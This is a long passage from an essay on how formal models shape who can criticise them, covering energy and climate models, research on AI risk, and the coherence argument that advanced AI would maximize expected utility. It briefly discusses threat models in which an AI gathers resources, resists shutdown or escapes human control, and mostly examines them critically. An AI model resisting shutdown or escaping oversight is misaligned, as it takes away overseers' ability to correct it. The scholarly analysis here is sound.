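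Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984), which called Keepin's misunderstanding "colossal". Häfele and Rogner said they had used the models to keep a huge number of figures for seven world regions consistent with each other, not to forecast. The original study had already said that its scenarios weren't predictions. They agreed that the supply model switches between options for the slightest cost advantage, and that its solutions look trivial once someone has found them. But they argued that the inputs came from years of research into resources and constraints, and that Keepin could do his simple arithmetic only because others had done that research.

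Häfele and Rogner also caught an error in Keepin's claim that nuclear power in North America would disappear by 2030 if its costs rose by 16% and the limit on coal mining rose by 7%. They put those two changes into the model and ran it again, which took about five minutes.

| Electricity in North America in 2030, low-growth scenario (average gigawatts) | Original | With Keepin's stated changes |
|---|---|---|
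| Conventional (light water) reactors | 190 | 123 |
| Fast breeder reactors | 301 | 37 |
| Coal | 52 | 382 |

Nuclear power shrank but didn't disappear. The difference arose because Keepin had raised the coal limit for 2030 by almost 40%, as his own appendix shows. The 7% applied only to the total over the whole period. Häfele and Rogner were right to correct this, but their new run also supports Keepin's main point, because with the changes he had described, nuclear output still fell by two-thirds and breeder output by almost 90%.

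Their defence also had a drawback. If the models only kept the figures consistent, they can't have made the conclusions robust. Häfele and Rogner replied that the robustness came from the study as a whole, including its qualitative research, and that informal judgment by the analysts was "a virtue, not a vice". Even if that is right, the case for breeder reactors depended on expert judgment, as Keepin had said. The criticism had a lasting effect. In *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, Schrattenholzer (1992), who had written the institute's own report on the supply model, was still writing about the "reverberations" of Keepin's and Wynne's articles.

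Checking the model took far less work than building it, but few people could do it. An earlier critic did not have the detailed documentation. Keepin had a place at the institute, a 570-page volume on the models and about two years for the work. He still published a misleading figure, which the modellers could expose in minutes. Authors can add an unsupported number to a model in a moment, but a critic has to find it among all the others, work out whether the conclusion depends on it, and convince people who have never seen the code.

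### Climate models and missing evidence

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a similar complaint about models that combine climate science with economics. Governments use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck 2015) compares William Nordhaus's estimate of $11 per ton with one of over $200 implied by Nicholas Stern's work.

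Economic models of climate change can differ widely in their estimates of the harm from emissions, mostly because of one parameter, the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $8 today at a rate of 5% a year, and about $370 at 1%. Some economists take the rate from financial markets, while others defend a much lower one on ethical grounds. According to the economist Robert Pindyck, a US government working group settled on 3% because all its members found it acceptable. He argues that people who have agreed on a rate hardly need the model.

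The discount rate is at least easy to see. The models also need an equation for how much warming harms the economy, and Pindyck says that neither theory nor data can supply one. In Nordhaus's model, the fraction of GDP that remains after T degrees of warming is:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + aT + bT²)

Pindyck points out that a modeller could just as well use T³ instead of T². If a is zero and b is chosen so that 3°C of warming costs 3% of GDP in both versions, the losses at 2°C are 1.4% with the square and 0.9% with the cube. At 7°C, they are 14% and 28%. Evidence from mild warming would barely distinguish the two equations, yet Pindyck thinks the case for strict climate policy depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe.

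Modellers often deal with uncertainty by giving each parameter a range of possible values and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck replies that the ranges are guesses too, and that every run uses the same doubtful equation. When he used three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, he got very different estimates of how much people should pay to prevent it. The same problem can affect AI forecasts that draw their inputs from guessed ranges. The blogger titotal and the philosopher David Thorstad have raised related objections to formal arguments about AI, titotal to a forecasting model and Thorstad to theorems on power-seeking.

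Pindyck believes that complicated models give weak arguments a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". His example is *The Limits to Growth*, a book from the early 1970s that used a computer simulation to warn that the world would soon run out of resources and grow poor. In his view, the simulation added little except numbers to a simple verbal argument. He says that argument ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and look for substitutes. He thinks people trusted the book partly because its model ran on a computer, but he offers no direct evidence for this. Economists also soon found the weak premise, and Nordhaus published a critique of a closely related model in 1973.

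### Whether it takes a model to beat a model

Economists often say that it takes a model to beat a model. Pindyck reports several versions of this argument from defenders of climate models. One is that even a very imperfect model is better than none. Another is that experts who give opinions without a model must have one in their heads, so it is better to write that model down.

Requiring critics to offer a better alternative is too demanding when they claim only that a conclusion lacks support. Keepin took no position on energy policy and offered no forecast of his own. He showed that a 2% difference between two guessed costs determined the role of the breeder reactor, and he didn't need a better guess to make that objection. The requirement also gives the most protection to the inputs that people know least about. If no data can settle how much damage 7°C of warming would do, no critic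 can supply a better equation, so the first guess would stand.

But the rule is partly justified when people have to act. A government that rejects both $11 and $200 as the social cost of carbon still has to decide how much to tax emissions, even if it chooses zero. A critic who says that a risk is low, and not just that nobody has shown it to be high, also needs reasons for the lower figure. And since every model of the future contains guesses, it's easy to call an input unsupported, but the objection matters only if changing that input within a reasonable range changes the conclusion.

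Pindyck accepts part of the burden and sketches a replacement. Experts would name a few catastrophic outcomes and give each a probability. In his example, there is a 20% chance that GDP falls by 10%, a 10% chance that it falls by 30% and a 5% chance that it falls by 50%. The expected loss is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of GDP

Dividing the present value of avoiding this loss by the emission cuts needed to avoid it gives a rough social cost of carbon. These inputs are opinions too, some of the experts may have got theirs from the models he rejects, and the result still depends on the discount rate. He claims only that everyone can see where the opinions enter the calculation, not that he has better evidence. His replacement therefore resembles Ord's two-number estimate of AI risk. In both, readers can see which inputs are opinions, but the equation leaves out the reasons for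 them.

### A review of research on AI risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, make this criticism of research on AI. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers out of 188. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They concluded that calculations of probabilities and dates are "very widespread" in this literature. In their view, such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make their authors look like experts who can predict the future.

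The review gives little evidence for this view. It doesn't report how many of the 81 papers contain a calculation, and its examples are few and mixed. Several papers only cite a survey in which experts, on average, put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50%. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, a dated prediction that doesn't necessarily involve a calculation. A third suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, a reassuring figure that needs as much support as an alarming one.

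Unlike Keepin, Bareis and colleagues don't examine any calculation to find the input that fails. They also don't test whether numbers make readers more trusting, so the aura remains a hypothesis. They acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but they limited their sample to peer-reviewed papers because they expected these to be more rigorous. This excludes forecasts published on websites, such as the AI Futures Model. In at least one paper in the sample, Thorstad does what Rodrik would hope for by identifying the growth assumptions behind predictions of an intelligence explosion and disputing them, citing physical limits and falling research productivity.

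The reviewers also complain that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on, which is easier to check. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, also stresses such constraints in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to Georgia Tech, he argues that an AI could not escape human control without robots, a power supply and the means to maintain itself, and that laws for particular uses of AI can restrain it.

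If an author leaves such an obstacle out of a model, a reader can check every number and still miss the omission, because the missing premise has no number. The review doesn't count these omissions either. But Bareis and colleagues have published their list of papers, so other researchers could count both the omissions and the calculations.

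## The view that formal models change who counts as a competent critic

Rodrik and Romer disagree about how mathematics affects an argument. Historians and sociologists of science have also studied how it affects the people who take part in the argument. When experts state a case in numbers, people who can work with those numbers gain influence, while other people's objections may go unanswered, whether or not they are sound.

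### Why experts turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts usually adopt strict numerical rules out of weakness, because outsiders don't trust their judgment. Critics often describe quantification instead as a way for experts to take power from everyone else. One of Porter's examples, in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996), is American accountancy. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that figures alone could mislead investors and that the public should rely on professional judgment, but they largely lost to regulators who insisted on standard categories.

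His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For years it chose projects in a cosy arrangement with members of Congress, who wanted projects in their own districts. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Railways competed with canals, and electricity companies competed with public dams, so both sent representatives to hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. The representatives asked, for example, how the Corps had estimated future freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed.

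Such questions could change the result. Suppose a canal costs $100 million and saves shippers $5 million a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those savings are worth about $129 million today, so the canal passes the test, but at 5% they are worth about $91 million and it fails. A railway that opposes the canal can therefore stop it by winning the argument about the interest rate.

Porter says that these opponents rarely won but made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion. The Corps had more trouble with a rival government agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits. The agencies measured these benefits differently and got contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than ten years.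 Officials then pushed for uniform methods, and agencies increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

Numbers therefore restrained the insiders in this case. But the outsiders who used them were large companies and a rival agency, all of which could pay for expertise. A farmer whose land would be flooded by the planned reservoir would have gained much less, unless someone was willing to express the farmer's objection in dollars.

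People who worry about an AI catastrophe are asking strangers to take seriously a danger that nobody has seen, and they won't persuade many by appealing to their own judgment. Porter's account implies that distrust is part of why they publish probabilities. Those probabilities give outsiders something to challenge, but this mainly helps outsiders who know how to criticise a probability estimate.

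### How economists treat other disciplines

When a field that prizes formal methods becomes powerful, it can end up citing little work from other fields, as economics did. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) reports that in 1997, 81% of citations in leading economics journals were to other work in economics. The equivalent figure was 59% for political science, 53% for anthropology and 52% for sociology.

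| Citing journal | To top economics journals | To top political science journals | To top sociology journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3% | 2.0% | 22% |

In a 2006 survey of American professors, 57.3% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25.3% of sociologists and 9.4% of psychologists. But only 44% of the 100 economists contacted replied, so that majority consists of about 25 people.

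Fourcade and colleagues suggest two explanations, which may both be true. Economists may agree more than other social scientists about what good work looks like, or senior economists may have more control over the field. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Economists on panels that award fellowships across disciplines had more uniform standards than most other panellists and were more confident about judging research in other fields. An economist Fourcade interviewed said that colleagues dismiss arguments from examples as "anecdotal". Dismissing such arguments excludes careless storytelling, but also critics whose best evidence is a few well-documented cases.

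Mathematics can't fully explain this insularity. Since the 1990s economists have moved from theory towards data and experiments, but Fourcade and colleagues say this has not greatly widened their connections with other disciplines. Finance professors use much of the same mathematics, but only 9.6% of those who answered the survey rejected the statement about interdisciplinary knowledge. Citation counts also don't show that anyone ignored a sound objection. Economists may cite few sociologists because little sociology bears on their questions.

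### Models that change what they describe

Critics can also lose an argument because people act on the model. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this in options trading. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The Black–Scholes equation calculates a price for the option using an estimate of the share's volatility, which is how much its price will fluctuate. For an option to buy a $100 share for $100 in a year, with an interest rate of zero, the equation gives a price of $7.97 if volatility is 20% a year and $11.92 if it is 30%.

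A trader who believes the lower estimate and sees the option selling for $10 can sell it and trade in the shares to offset the risk. If enough traders do this, the market price falls towards $7.97. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo concluded in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory fitted prices so well partly because traders traded on it in this way, and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. They also credit economics with making trade in derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else) respectable again. Many modern derivatives were illegal as recently as 1970. MacKenzie reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) that contracts worth $165.6 trillion were outstanding by the end of 2002.

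This effect is easy to overstate. Healy (2006) explains in *MacKenzie's Engine* that people's beliefs trivially shape markets, since people create markets. The other extreme is what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that traders would have made any formula come true if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it. Using a model can even make it less accurate, an effect MacKenzie and Bamford name in *Counterperformativity*. For example, suppose many funds sell when prices fall because they follow a model that assumes a fund's sales don't affect prices. Their sales can push prices down further.

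Models of AI risk have no obvious equivalent of options trading. A forecast of rapid progress might attract investment that makes the forecast come true, or frighten governments into slowing AI down. In either case, events alone wouldn't show whether critics of the forecast had been right about its evidence. But anyone who says that a forecast had such an effect needs to show that it changed what investors or governments did.

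### The community behind the models

Many people who build and read models of AI risk know each other. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this came about by examining web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The groups share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

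Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates AI on web forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Such a person would learn from one set of people which questions matter and which arguments are good. Members of this community now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their standards can affect which objections are considered there.

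The study deliberately concentrates on this one community and doesn't look in depth at others, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who work on present-day harms, so it can't show that people in AI safety are more closed to outsiders than people elsewhere. Sociologists, for example, also mostly cite one another. A shared education also doesn't show that what people learned is wrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that building a separate intellectual world outside universities freed researchers from academia's burdens, but that they perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

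People also disagree about who belongs to the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition is in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. It would count someone who studies biased hiring software and objects to a model of extinction as a colleague, while a narrower definition would make them an outsider.

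### Who defines existential risk

Before anyone can estimate an existential risk, they have to decide what counts as one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group with unusual values has made this decision for everybody. The best-known definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for "desirable future development". If people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe by his classification. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put this in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

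They call the outlook behind the definition the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism, which values the development of beings beyond today's humans, and total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total well-being. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they object to relying on it alone when everyone's future is at stake.

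A made-up example shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose a government is considering a permanent halt to AI development.

| | No halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of survival without advanced technology | 10% | 20% |
| Existential risk if both outcomes count | 15% | 22% |

The halt reduces the risk of extinction by more than half but increases existential risk as Bostrom defines it. A critic can accept every probability in the table and still reject the conclusion without using any mathematics. If the published model includes only the bottom row, though, the critic may seem to be changing the subject.

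Later definitions refer to humanity's "potential" or to "expected value" without saying what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp consider these seemingly more neutral definitions worse in one respect, because readers can more easily reject values that an author states openly. They also complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of different futures, and letting a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking.

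### How readers received the criticism

When Cremer and Kemp released the paper in December 2021, Cremer described its reception in a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*. The paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, roughly half of whom the pair had chosen because they expected disagreement. She wrote that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, mainly because they feared offending the field's funders. Others thanked the pair privately but would not say the same in public.

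Several funders replied beneath the post. MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to fund in-depth criticism. A commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors about funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders. The head of another fund, EA Funds, said it was interested in paying for critiques. These replies suggest the fear may have been exaggerated, and Cremer had said she didn't know whether it was justified. But researchers who stay silent out of fear don't find out how funders would have responded. A later post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), argues that people judge such promises by which projects get money, and that few if any of those projects are deep critiques.

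A commenter called Rubi thought Cremer and Kemp's paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued. Rubi wrote that it covered too many topics and ignored the obvious replies, such as the point that democratic votes leave out future generations. Another was the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, an alternative to outright bans that the paper had criticised. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects the field's best-known papers to address every counterargument.

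Rubi also pointed out that people who accept a field's main ideas will struggle to tell a bad criticism from one that challenges those ideas. The paper contains little mathematics, so any resistance it met had little to do with readers' ability to follow equations.

### Putting the sceptics' case into numbered premises

Sceptics of AI risk have often complained about the formal arguments of people who are worried about it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three of the sceptics' own arguments from the popular media, rewrote each as a list of numbered premises, and found all three unconvincing. A numbered list in plain English isn't a formal model, but it has a similar effect on critics, because their case now has to succeed in a form that specialists chose.

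The best known of the three is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does. In simplified form, the reconstruction is:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
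2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that such talk causes the hype, and that ChatGPT's success explains it more simply. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries too. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity, and concern about one danger can increase concern about others.

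This helps sceptics by showing them what evidence they need. But the numbered version also makes their task harder, because its first premise requires all four effects to be real, though one might be enough to cause a distraction. If each effect had an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance of all four would be about 6%, and of at least one about 94%. Swoboda and colleagues examine the effects one by one, so the stricter premise didn't decide their verdict.

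The conclusion also doesn't specify how large the distraction is. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some distraction, but call the sceptics' claims "largely unsupported". Part of their evidence is that interest in current harms has held steady or grown, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. If funding for work on current harms rose from $100 million to $110 million, but would otherwise have reached $130 million, the sceptics would be right.

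An editorial in *Nature* also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion and excludes other perspectives. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, questioned the credibility of people who promote AI and then warn that it is dangerous. Both complaints could be justified even if governments paid full attention to present harms. The reconstruction includes the *Nature* complaint only as one possible cause of distraction and leaves out Gebru's point about credibility.

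Swoboda and colleagues say that they were not aiming for "exegetic accuracy" and that they don't attribute the premises to any particular person. They wanted to give these arguments the academic scrutiny they had mostly lacked, and they invite corrections. Their verdict therefore applies only to the arguments as they wrote them down, and it doesn't show that Gebru was wrong. They could easily have tested the reconstruction by asking the critics if they accepted it.

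### Lack of skill and lack of standing

Technical standards also keep out bad objections. Suppose critics send a group of modellers 100 objections, of which 20 are sound, and the modellers answer only those that identify a particular equation or number. The rule might let through 15 of the sound objections and only 8 of the unsound ones. Sound objections would then make up 65% of those the modellers consider in full, up from 20%, which would save them a lot of time. The harm depends on which five sound objections they miss. If all five come from people who know how companies or governments behave, the modellers will keep missing the same kind of mistake while believing they have answered their critics.

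Interactive tools can reduce the effort needed to challenge a model. Visitors to the AI Futures Project's website, for example, can change its forecasting model's inputs without reading the equations. A similar tool could let readers change the values in the table about halting AI. If they unticked "survival without advanced technology", they would see the recommendation reverse. But readers can change only what the designer lets them change. Someone who thinks the model omits a cause, or who disputes a word's meaning, still has to persuade the modeller to rebuild the model. Tools also can't make anyone listen to a critic, and they are little help if an important input is a company's secret.

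Such tools help people who lack technical skill, but those who lack standing need something else, such as independent funding or an editor who insists on a reply. Experiments could help to show which problem a particular critic has. Researchers could send modellers the same objection under different names and affiliations. If it gets more serious answers under the name of a well-known AI safety group than under that of an unknown sociologist, standing matters. The researchers could then keep the name fixed and send some modellers the objection in prose and others a version with equations. If the version with equations gets better answers, critics who can't write equations are at a disadvantage, even when their point is the same.

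Existing cases offer weaker evidence. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That suggests standing mattered more than skill, but it is one author's impression of only about 20 reviewers, whom the author knew. Better evidence would come from critics who know the mathematics but don't belong to the community, or who belong but don't know the mathematics. Even critics with both advantages can fail, as Romer did when he objected to Lucas and Moll's paper.

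## Do theorems show that advanced AI would maximize expected utility?

According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. This worries people because a maximizer with almost any goal would seem to have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. For about fifteen years, defenders of the argument cited theorems to support its main premise, so its history is a test of whether citing mathematics discourages readers from checking a claim.

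The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in papers in 2007 and 2008. He wrote that any system can represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, most fully in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he later posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He asks why an AI would use expected utility merely because it appears in all the textbooks, and answers that an agent that doesn't use it will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would leave it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.

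In outline, the argument is:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

### What the best-known theorem proves

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The theorem has four axioms, or conditions on the agent's preferences:

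- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when that chance is too low.

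An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose cake is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and getting nothing is the worst, with a utility of 0. If the agent likes a banana exactly as much as a 70% chance of cake, the banana's utility is 0.7. Independence implies that replacing the banana with that gamble inside any larger gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the larger gamble. A 50% chance of a banana therefore has a utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of cake.

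The theorem contains nothing about trades or losses. It also can't show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, so the coherence argument needs some other reason to think that an advanced AI would satisfy them.

### Money pumps

Yudkowsky's essay gives that reason using money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent for each improvement. They start with a mushroom slice and pay a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to get mushroom back. They now have the slice they started with and three cents less, and repeating the cycle a thousand times would cost them $30.

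Another of the essay's examples concerns independence. In experiments, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u stands for utility and getting nothing has a utility of 0, these preferences require:

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million)

Doubling both sides of the second line contradicts the first, so no utilities fit both preferences. A trader can exploit someone with these preferences by using a switch that selects either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. The trader sets the switch to the certain $1 million and announces a coin toss. The person will get nothing on heads and whatever the switch selects on tails. Before the toss, they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so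 they pay a cent to move the switch to the larger prize. If the coin lands tails, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved them one cent on heads and two cents on tails.

These examples show that some departures from maximizing expected utility leave an agent worse off, but the argument holds only if all of them do. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that he had given only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He pointed to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the full proof, but said he didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He still concluded that there were "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and named theorems with difficult proofs that most readers would have to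 take on trust.

### What the cited theorems leave out

In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems people had cited and reported that none establishes the argument's first premise.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Agents that satisfy the four axioms maximize expected utility, and no others do | It doesn't cover dominated strategies |
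| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't cover dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
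| Complete class | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does link expected utility to dominated strategies. But it covers only agents that already have complete preferences, so it can't show that an AI must have them. In a 2007 paper, Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of axioms. Thornley replied that the derivation overlooks both completeness and continuity.

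Philosophers have also used money pumps to defend the axioms, notably Johan Gustafsson in a 2022 book. These arguments rely on further assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices, so their conclusions aren't theorems. Thornley concentrated on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

### An agent that can't rank everything

An agent can violate completeness even though it always has to do something, because it may not prefer either of two options and still not be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

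Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A, but can't rank B against either. No utilities fit these preferences, because B would have to equal both A+ and A, which differ. Now suppose the agent owns A+ and a trader makes two offers:

1. The trader offers B in exchange for A+. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A in exchange for B. The agent has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

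If the agent accepts both offers, it has given away a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to accept either one. Thornley proposed that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, this rule forbids it to take A, so it keeps the album. It doesn't consider the album worse than what it started with, so it has avoided the loss without maximizing expected utility.

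An agent that has transitive strict preferences and can foresee its offers never has to act against its preferences to follow the rule. Suppose two options remain, the rule forbids one because it is worse than something the agent already turned down, and the agent likes the other even less. By transitivity, both are worse than what it turned down, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned it down.

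Readers soon found problems with the rule. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and then loses the toss. Someone then offers it $49. The rule forbids the agent from accepting, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was a mistake and limited the rule to cases in which the agent hasn't learned the result of a gamble in the meantime.

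The rule also makes choices depend on the past. Two agents that both own the album might respond differently to the same offer of the egg, because only one once owned the egg and the dollar. Gustafsson holds that what is rational now depends only on what the agent can still get. Thornley answers that the coherence argument depends on a prediction of how AI will behave, and an AI could easily remember what it has turned down if that saves it from losses. Another commenter replied that such an agent would come to look as if it had complete preferences, because each choice would restrict later ones. Thornley agreed that this would happen once the agent had faced a wide enough variety of choices, but said that it might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

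A harder case reverses the order of the trades. Suppose the agent owns A and can trade it for B, and then B for A+. If it keeps A, it misses out on A+, a better version of A. Thornley used this case against researcher John Wentworth's rule that agents should trade only for things they strictly prefer. But as worded, Thornley's own rule also allows the agent to keep A, since it has not yet turned down A+. To avoid the loss, the agent would have to compare whole plans before making its first choice. An advanced AI could plausibly do this, but it would have to be added to the rule.

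The assumption of foresight is also doubtful, and Thornley grew less sure that it suits predictions about AI. But without foresight, complete preferences don't protect an agent from avoidable losses either. An agent might turn down $10 because it wrongly expects an offer of $11, and then get only $9.

### A quarrel over the title

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected in the comments that Thornley's title was false because the cited theorems exist and are about coherence in some sense. He argued that someone could just as well write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, a result about voting systems, don't always hold. He also doubted that the people Thornley cited believed that every advanced AI must maximize expected utility.

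Thornley replied that people could use the term "coherence theorems" however they liked. On any definition, either no such theorems exist or they don't support the argument's conclusion. Thornley also said that the post attacked a weaker claim than Habryka thought, namely that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. No cited theorem proves even that. Habryka was right that the title invites misreading, but the objection to the premise doesn't depend on the title.

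Yudkowsky joined the discussion and tried to supply the missing theorem. He argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. An agent that avoids this must therefore have complete preferences, and the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the proof. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would refuse the swap that completes the pump. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that isn't coherent but also isn't dominated, and Thornley gave one similar to the example of the egg and the album. Other readers then asked how that agent was dominated, and no one in the thread answered directly.

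### Why even twitching can maximize utility

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in computer science, challenged the argument at a later step. He pointed out that even if a capable AI does maximize expected utility, we can't predict from this what it will do, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer if the utility function assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The robot has no use for money or power, so being a maximizer can't by itself make an AI dangerous.

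Money-pump arguments have the same problem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could say it had pumped the traveller for money, but the traveller wanted the trip. Whether a series of trades counts as a loss depends on what the agent values, so the argument needs a bridging premise about those values, which no theorem supplies.

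If outcomes are whole histories, such as "mushroom pizza after two swaps", every agent maximizes something, so the coherence argument's conclusion is true but rules out no behaviour. If outcomes are things such as pizza slices and eggs, the conclusion rules out some behaviour, but the agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample. Defenders of the argument therefore need to say which outcomes an AI will care about and support that claim with evidence from how people build and train it.

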